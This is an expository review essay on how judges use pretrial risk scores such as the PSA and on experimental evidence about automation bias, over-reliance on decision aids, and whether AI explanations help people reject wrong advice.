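According to Nielsen and colleagues, judges were more lenient than the score implied toward young defendants and less lenient toward black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences. Stevenson and Doleac think these departures from the advice suggest that judges had goals besides preventing crime. For example, youth raises a defendant's score on instruments such as the PSA, but a judge who fully understands the prediction may still consider youth a reason for mercy.

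The pattern by race is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may be the cause. Facts missing from the data could explain part of the difference, but the result shows why a court cannot judge fairness by examining the tool alone. Even if a score treated two groups alike, judges could create a disparity by making exceptions more readily for one of them.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but slightly more people would have reoffended. This is roughly what the legislature wanted. The simulation assumes that people whom judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption would be wrong if judges had good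 reasons for their choices.

Risk assessments had better results in Travis County, Texas. In January 2013, the county went from giving judges no risk assessments to giving them one for 75 per cent of defendants. Sloan and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Nielsen and colleagues, compared defendants before and after the change. Judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer before trial, as the county had intended, and racial disparities did not grow. The comparison is fairly convincing because the change was sudden, so defendants in December and January should be much alike. But if the county changed anything else at the same time, the comparison can't separate those effects from the tool's.

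Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of such reforms, covering more than 1.4 million people in 30 places. After courts or corrections agencies adopted a risk assessment, the odds of being locked up fell to 0.63 times their earlier level. If half of all defendants had been in custody before, about 39 per cent would be afterward. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but few courts would consider it small if it were real.

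The tools may not be the reason that fewer people were detained. Viljoen and colleagues judged about half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, often because a court had introduced the tool along with other reforms. A county that adopts the PSA in the same year that it abolishes bail for minor offences will detain fewer people even if its judges ignore the scores. When the researchers removed 11 weaker studies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This alone does not show that the tools had no effect, because any effect is harder to detect with half as many studies. But the remaining studies also disagreed about the direction of the effect, which suggests that there may be no single effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already argued, in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them.

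### Would judges respond more if every case had a score?

The trials assume that showing a judge a score in one case has no effect on how she decides the next. Raji and Liu think this is unlikely. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may ignore the scores so that she treats everyone the same way. If so, a trial would understate the influence the tool would have if every case came with a score.

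They turn this idea into a simple model. When the advice differs from what the judge would otherwise do, the probability that she follows it is b + a × s. Here s is the share of her cases that have come with a score, b is her willingness to follow a tool she hardly ever sees, and a is how much familiarity adds to that willingness when every case comes with a score. Suppose b is 0.1 and a is 0.4. In a trial that gives her scores in half of her cases, she follows the advice in 30 per cent of disagreements. If the court adopts the tool for every case, she follows it in 50 per cent.

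Suppose also that in 20 of every 100 cases the tool recommends cash bail when she would not have set it, and that it never recommends against cash bail when she would have. In the trial, seeing the score raises her use of cash bail by six percentage points. If she saw a score in every case, the increase would be ten points. Even a flawlessly run trial would therefore underestimate the effect the court cares about, which is the effect of providing a score in every case.

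Other assumptions lead to the opposite error. If a court can closely monitor only a few people, a judge may respond to the first few "high risk" scores and disregard the rest. Each score would then have less influence as the number of scores grew. A judge may also lose trust as she sees more mistakes, though at bail she would see only some of them.

Raji and Liu tested their models on the Dane County data by simulating the decisions of additional, invented judges. Changing the share of scored cases that each judge saw changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The factor of ten is less alarming than it sounds because the trial included only 154 non-white women, and even a small absolute change can multiply a small estimate. More importantly, the researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond to the share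 of scored cases, so the results show how much this could matter but not whether real judges do it.

The Dane County data cannot show whether the share of cases that come with a score affects a judge's decisions. Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant evidence that they did. But Raji and Liu point out that this test only varies the order of the cases. The judge saw the PSA in about half of them whatever their order, so the test could not detect an effect of the overall share. To detect one, researchers would have to give some judges a score in every case and others in few or none, but this study had only one judge. Previous research had mostly treated a judge's willingness to follow a tool as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu cite Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky,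 as an example.

The effect was larger in Travis County, where three-quarters of defendants had a score, which fits the idea that scores influence judges more as judges become familiar with them. But the scores' influence faded in Virginia, even though every eligible case had one.

### Who overrides well, and why judges override at all

An override helps if the judge has important information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, investigated which judges make helpful overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study covered 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

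To find out how, Angelova and colleagues collected facts from the case reports that were not in the original data, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions. Adding the new facts made the model better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. So the successful judges seem to have used this information systematically.

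The two groups also reacted to different facts. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Judges may rely on it because it seems like an obvious reason to worry that a defendant will leave. With only 62 judges the evidence is suggestive, but courts could act on it by showing judges which of their reasons for overriding have predicted outcomes in the past, instead of telling them to override more or less often.

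Judges also override the advice for reasons unrelated to prediction. In Virginia they seem to have weighed mercy or other goals against the risk. In Utah some may have doubted that a release condition would work. One judge whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed rejected the PSA outright for domestic violence cases. These judges may understand the advice well, so explaining the score more clearly would probably not change their decisions.

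Others complete the risk assessment but often make decisions inconsistent with it. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Miller and Maloney, who estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use risk assessment tools complied only in this formal sense. Nielsen and colleagues connect this with a 2018 study in which Stevenson found that the effects of risk assessment shrink over time after it is introduced, probably because judges return to their old way of working. If this is right, a court that evaluates a new tool in its first few months will overestimate its long-term influence.

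Fear of blame is another plausible reason judges override the advice. A judge who releases someone may have to answer for what that person does next, while nobody can prove that a person in jail would have behaved well. This fear would make judges override mainly toward caution, as they did in Utah. But the Dane County judge overrode mainly toward leniency, so fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation. A simple dislike of algorithms cannot be the whole explanation either, since the advice changed some decisions in both places.

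### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on algorithmic advice, and that it should ease fears of automation bias. They base this mainly on the lack of an effect in Dane County and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia, and also note how often judges override the advice. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and that more research is needed on how overrides change over time.

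The conclusion fairly describes what researchers have found in these courts, but it is a weaker basis for reassurance because none of these findings measures over-reliance. They are averages over all cases, and over-reliance concerns only the cases in which the advice is wrong.

We cannot tell from a judge's override rate alone whether she relies too much on a tool's advice. Suppose the tool gives bad advice in 300 of 1,000 cases, and she overrides it in 300 cases, a rate of 30 per cent. If she overrides exactly the bad advice, she has not over-relied on the tool at all. If she overrides 100 pieces of bad advice and 200 pieces of good advice, she has followed bad advice 200 times and rejected good advice 200 times.

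An unchanged number of mistakes is just as ambiguous. If advice changes 60 decisions in 1,000, correcting 30 mistakes and causing 30 new ones, the total stays the same, but 30 defendants are worse off because the judge followed it. This could have happened in Dane County. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 948 cases in which the judge saw the PSA, and the recommendations were worse, on average, than the judge's own decisions for two of the three outcomes. We cannot tell from an average whether the judge deferred only when the advice was good.

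The trial's design allows a more direct test, using only the defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. About the same share of them in each half of the trial would have come back to court if released on a signature bond. If a smaller share both received a signature bond and came back when the judge could see the recommendation, the recommendation must have led the judge to set unnecessary bail for some defendants. The difference between the two shares would measure the harm from following bad advice, separately from the benefit of following good advice. The estimate would have a wide margin of error with only about 340 such defendants in each half, but the Utah trial is five times as large.

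The score's influence on judges declined in Virginia, but a judge who has learned to ignore it in routine cases may still rely on it when a case is difficult or the day has been long. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload and thinking style affect how people respond to decision aids, and the court studies have measured neither.

Automation bias is even harder to detect from decisions alone. If a judge with a printout does not ask Daniel about his missed hearing, but would have ordered monthly meetings even if she had asked, her decision is the same with and without the PSA. Comparing outcomes will not reveal that she stopped asking. Researchers would have to record the questions judges ask at hearings with and without a score. In Utah, where judges decided from a file, researchers could have tracked how often judges looked up a defendant's criminal record themselves.

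The review also includes some evidence that points the other way. Among the studies of anchoring, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used calculation errors in sentencing guidelines as a natural experiment. If judges anchor on a miscalculated guideline, they are clearly over-relying on it. Judges may feel more bound by a sentencing guideline than by a risk score, but researchers could look for the same effect with risk scores. In Dane County, staff calculated the PSA by searching online records, so they probably missed a conviction or counted a hearing wrongly now and then. Researchers could recalculate the scores to find those cases, then check whether the errors affected the judge's decisions.

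## When do professionals rely too much on decision aids?

Court records rarely show which advice was wrong, so researchers have learned most about over-reliance from other professions, where they can plant errors and watch how people respond. Pilots and doctors have overlooked problems that an aid failed to flag and followed advice they had reason to doubt, and experience only partly protected them. Child-welfare staff in one US county coped much better with a faulty risk score. Child-welfare work resembles judging more than radiology does, but the staff could also look up the correct records, which a judge in a short hearing may be unable to do.

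### Missed problems and bad instructions

Over-reliance can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, or commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose a defendant has no record and low PSA scores but, according to the police report, threatened a witness. A judge who sees the low scores and only skims the report may make an omission error by missing the threat. A judge who knows about Daniel's hospital stay but orders level 2 because the PSA recommended it makes a commission error.

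*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that produced both errors. In a flight simulation, eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to press a button. Across 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

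Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed only 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Yet they did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the other group. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. The totals alone don't show this over-reliance, and the averages from Dane County have the same limitation.

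Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction reduced either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two errors and how to avoid them averaged 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for a problem the aid has missed.

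In a study from the same decade, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots made such errors too. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful people feel more responsible. When describing their decisions, pilots also tended to remember signals that had never appeared. If judges do the same, their stated reasons for accepting a recommendation may include facts they never checked.

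### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these errors to people giving less attention to whatever the aid already monitors when they have several competing tasks. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third, but trained students still followed more than two in six wrong instructions.

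Checking less can be a sensible way to use limited attention. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, q the probability that a check would reveal the error, h the harm from following wrong advice, and c the cost of a check. A check is worth making if

p × q × h > c

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches four out of five errors, and following wrong advice causes 50 minutes of extra work. If the aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each check saves four minutes of that work on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If the aid is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, a check saves less than a minute on average, so it isn't worth making. A person who stops checking at that point saves time overall but will follow nearly every remaining error.

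The calculation also assumes that the person who skips the check bears the harm. But when a judge saves a minute by not asking Daniel about his missed hearing, Daniel is the one who has to attend the monthly meetings.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on over-reliance on decision aids, focusing on healthcare. They observe that most studies find better overall performance with clinical decision aids, but that people often fail to recognize the new errors these aids can introduce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites the example of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

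Dratsch and colleagues (2023) planted the errors themselves. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

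| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap is probably due to correct suggestions improving accuracy, so the table overstates how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. But wrong advice can still be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline.

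The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30 per cent of the later mammograms. A hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong so often, so radiologists in practice should see fewer wrong suggestions. They might also check each suggestion less carefully, for the reason the calculation above illustrates.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a newer trial that tested whether doctors with some training in AI do better. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

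Doctors who received unaltered recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors who received the flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three must have been about 29 percentage points. The course evidently did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it. This trial, too, compared flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

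Doctors can rely too much on a decision aid in one setting and too little in another. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received material from a chatbot before seeing a patient. A classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of colleagues who had received nothing. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. But a doctor who copies a sound assessment may write much the same note as one who reaches it alone,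 and similar notes on average are weak evidence about the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### A county with a faulty risk score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that most research on automation bias concerns diagnostic tasks, in which an expert such as a radiologist tries to work out something that is already true. In prediction tasks, such as when a judge at a bail hearing has to predict what someone will do, researchers have more often discussed algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

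De-Arteaga and two colleagues studied a prediction task in which some of the advice was wrong by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. When the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate. A software fault made some database queries return zero, so staff saw wrong scores for some families, though the errors were usually small. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions, using 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017.

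The tool clearly changed what staff did. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that should have required a supervisor's approval to dismiss. Afterward, they investigated 71 per cent. But staff did not simply follow the scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the investigations into calls with too low a score led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations in that band.

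Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated noticeably fewer of the families with inflated scores only in the highest band. When the software wrongly required a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all calls where it displayed this requirement. Nobody knows how many of those families they would have investigated without the tool.

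Staff may never have suspected that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could see the correct records in the county's database. Someone who decides mainly from these sources, and only partly from the score, will tend to agree with the correct score more than with the faulty one. Relying on these sources helps families as much as spotting the error would.

Among calls that should have had the highest scores, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it is unclear why staff investigated them more often after the tool was introduced. The tool may have led staff to look harder at families' records in general, or the calls with much too low a score may have been alarming for other reasons.

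De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the staff's access to the original data and time to inspect it. The staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People who start the job with the tool may never acquire that skill, and the study does not show how they would do.

### Following advice about some people more than others

Over-reliance may also depend on whom the advice is about. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc study selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that matches a stereotype, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines it in hiring. A judge who associates young black men with crime might immediately accept a high risk score for a black defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for a white one. If so, her average rate of following advice would not show the difference.

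Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, as De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize it, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the tool more, which widened the racial gap across the state. Stereotypes could explain the difference in overrides, but so could facts that the judges saw and the tool did not use. In Allegheny County, by contrast, investigations of the calls with the highest correct scores increased for both black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

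### What raises and lowers over-reliance

Workload and time pressure tend to make over-reliance worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when they are juggling several tasks, are at the end of a shift and have an aid that is usually reliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, users also defer more as the output becomes harder to confirm independently. Both findings fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the errors it is likely to reveal, since checking takes more effort when a person is tired or busy and reveals fewer errors when it is hard to do well.

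The evidence on past reliability is hard to interpret. According to the table of correlations for Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but the text of the report describes the opposite relationship. Even if the table is right, the cause is uncertain. Doubt may have led students to check more, or students who checked more may have found more failures.

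Experience can reduce or increase over-reliance. It helped the radiologists, and clinicians who are confident in their own decisions tend to depend less on technology. But PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* also cites evidence that familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information. It is therefore worth measuring experience with the task separately from experience with the aid.

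Results on accountability also conflict. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found no such effect when they held professional pilots accountable. The pilots may already have felt so responsible for their passengers' safety that the experiment added little.

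### Which of these conditions hold at a bail hearing?

Bail hearings may last only two or three minutes, so judges certainly face a similar workload. Of the findings from other professions, the one that applies best to these hearings is that people tend to miss problems their decision aid doesn't flag. Students, pilots and clinicians have all made this error in quite different work, and it depends on a limit of attention that judges share. We should expect a judge who sees a low risk score to look less carefully for a threat in the police report, although nobody has measured how much less.

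The medical experiments are also a fair guide to how judges handle advice based on a wrong or missing fact. If a report lists a conviction that belongs to another man of the same name, the judge can find evidence of the error, much as a radiologist can when given a bad suggestion. But if the facts are correct and a defendant with a low risk score later misses court, the judge will have had no sign that the prediction would fail. We therefore cannot use the radiologists' results to estimate what percentage of wrong predictions a judge would follow.

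Experience may protect judges less than it protected radiologists. A radiologist can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, whereas a judge gets little feedback, and only about people she released. She may therefore learn that low scores can be wrong but have no chance to learn the same about high ones.

Fear of blame could have the same effect on the judge. In the calculation, it increases h, the harm from following wrong advice, when the advice is to release someone. She would then have more reason to check lenient advice than harsh advice, so when she relied too much on the advice, she would mostly err by being needlessly harsh.

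Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations, the most direct evidence from judges, is a reason not to assume that fear of blame makes judges follow harsh advice. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the results, judges in Maryland tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low in cases of violent crime. However, sentencing guidelines are not risk scores, and a judge who sentences someone to three years instead of five attracts less blame than one who releases a man who then kills.

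The experiments on pilots and doctors also did not reproduce judicial independence. Judges who take pride in making up their own minds will probably resist an explicit instruction better than Skitka's students did. That pride may not protect them from omission errors, because a judge who fails to ask about a missed hearing doesn't feel she is obeying anyone. No study cited here has tested either guess.

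Allegheny County offers the closest comparison, since its staff had to predict behaviour in real cases with serious consequences. A source of information separate from the score helped them. The criminal record on the Dane County judge's printout was not separate, because staff there had calculated the PSA from it. If the Dane County staff had overlooked a conviction, it would have been missing from both the score and the list beside it. The judge could not have found the error by checking the printout, and would have needed the police officer's account or one of the lawyers to mention the conviction.

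## Do explanations help people notice that the advice is wrong?

In most experiments on whether explanations help people keep good advice and reject bad advice, the explanations either made no clear difference or made people accept more of the advice, right or wrong. Explanations have helped people catch errors mainly when they made the answer quick to check, which an explanation of a risk score rarely does.

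### What an explanation would have to change

Suppose a decision aid answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant will miss court, and is right with probability a. The person using it rejects wrong advice with probability d and right advice with probability f. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so the probability that the final decision is right is

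a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

If an aid is right in 700 of 1,000 cases (a = 0.70), and a judge rejects 40 per cent of its wrong advice (d = 0.40) and 20 per cent of its right advice (f = 0.20), she keeps 560 of the 700 right answers and corrects 120 of the 300 wrong ones. She is therefore right in 680 cases. She would have been right in 700 if she had always followed the aid, even though she is twice as likely to reject bad advice as good advice. She beats the aid only if (1 − a)d is larger than af, which here means rejecting bad advice at more than about 2.3 times the rate at which she rejects good advice.

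An explanation could change her decisions in different ways:

| Effect of the explanation | Right advice she rejects (of 700) | Wrong advice she rejects (of 300) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 120 | 680 |
| She trusts the aid more | 70 | 60 | 690 |
| She spots errors better | 140 | 180 | 740 |

When she trusts the aid more, her accuracy improves slightly, but she follows 240 pieces of bad advice instead of 180. Better accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone notice errors. To show that, researchers have to test people on both right and wrong advice and report the results separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but its cases included only correct advice, so it can measure f but not d.

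### Explanations make advice more persuasive

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A program got 87 per cent of the reviews right, while workers on their own got 51.1 per cent, about the same as chance. Workers who saw the program's answer got 61.9 per cent right. Those who also saw a heatmap shading the ten words that counted most in the program's calculation got 72.5 per cent.

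Workers who saw the heatmap were 10.6 points more accurate, but they could barely tell the program's wrong answers from its right ones. They followed the program 78.7 per cent of the time, which, together with their accuracy, implies that they rejected about 26 per cent of its wrong answers and 21 per cent of its right ones. The program was wrong in only 13 per cent of cases, so better error-spotting can account for at most 3.4 of the 10.6 points. The rest must have come from accepting more of the right answers.

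A heatmap that shaded words at random made workers follow the program more often, though less than the real heatmap did. Stating the program's accuracy also made them follow it more often, even when the statement falsely claimed that the program was right only 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers added that this meant "5 out of 10 times", the effect largely disappeared. A court that prints an accuracy figure beside a score might make the score more persuasive even if the figure is low.

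Lai and Tan's workers had good reason to follow the program because it was much better at the task than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good, so that nobody could do well just by deferring. The study's 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

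On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent right, and people who also saw the words the answer was based on got 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so both f and d fell and the effects roughly cancelled out.

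The book reviews were an exception, as people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone usually got right, so participants may have noticed some obvious errors and become more sceptical.

Bansal and colleagues also showed people reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On a question with four possible answers, someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. A judge who doubts the recommendation of level 2 for Daniel likewise has to decide between a monthly phone call and something stricter.

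Newer experiments show much the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow more of the advice, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

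Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had made the advice right 75 per cent of the time either way. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change their decisions. A judge might similarly be reassured to see that both of Daniel's scores are 4, even though the PSA calculates them from many of the same facts.

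Experiments on tasks closer to a judge's have been no more encouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists one by Green and Chen on pretrial detention and three by other researchers on predicting reoffending. In all four, the explanation showed how much each factor had contributed to the model's prediction. None found that people working with the model did better than both people alone and the model alone.

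### Clinicians choosing a drug

Professionals might use explanations better than online workers do, since they can tell whether a reason is sensible. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and a clinician scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

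The clinicians made five choices without help and 12 with recommendations that supposedly came from machine-learning models. A third of these were wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
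- a relevant prescribing rule, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rule | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.357. Wrong recommendations lowered their average to 0.299 overall, while correct ones raised it to 0.384, though the rise could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation with the four facts did significantly worse than they did without help. However, the four kinds of presentation did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't prove that listing facts is worse than giving no explanation. They also give little reason to think that any of the explanations protected clinicians from bad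 advice.

The clinicians also made little use of good advice. They would have scored 0.667 by choosing the recommended drug every time, but they averaged 0.356 with the recommendations, the same as without them. This comparison depends on treating the five experts' view as the truth. Clinicians who average 0.357 by that standard may simply disagree with the experts about what to prescribe.

Neurosurgeons read brain scans more accurately when they saw an AI's predictions, but explanations of those predictions added no significant benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an image highlighting the areas behind the prediction. With only 25 scans per person,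 the study could have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An example of the second result would be a judge who gets 680 cases right with an aid that gets 700 right on its own.

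In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, explanations from the system made no significant difference. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite tested this directly and also found no additional benefit. The results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

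In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both when identifying birds and when spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. They spotted only 55 per cent of the fake reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved by itself.

The Dane County judge did better than the PSA's recommendations on two of three outcomes, so by this pattern the judge should have gained from seeing them, but the small trial there found no significant improvement. The pattern is also an average over very different experiments, whose results varied far more than chance would explain, so it cannot predict what will happen in any particular court.

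### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a study of people solving mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. Most explanations take about as much effort to check as the problem takes to solve, so they don't encourage checking. If this is right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when the problem is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

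The 731 participants across the experiments had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. The researchers also tested the same route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which took much more work to check. With the list, over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted route and about the same as with no explanation.

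In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people will readily reject bad advice if they can see at a glance that it is bad.

Based on results like these, Fok and Weld propose a general rule that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a person can verify where Einstein was born by reading a highlighted sentence from a reliable biography. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may be scathing.

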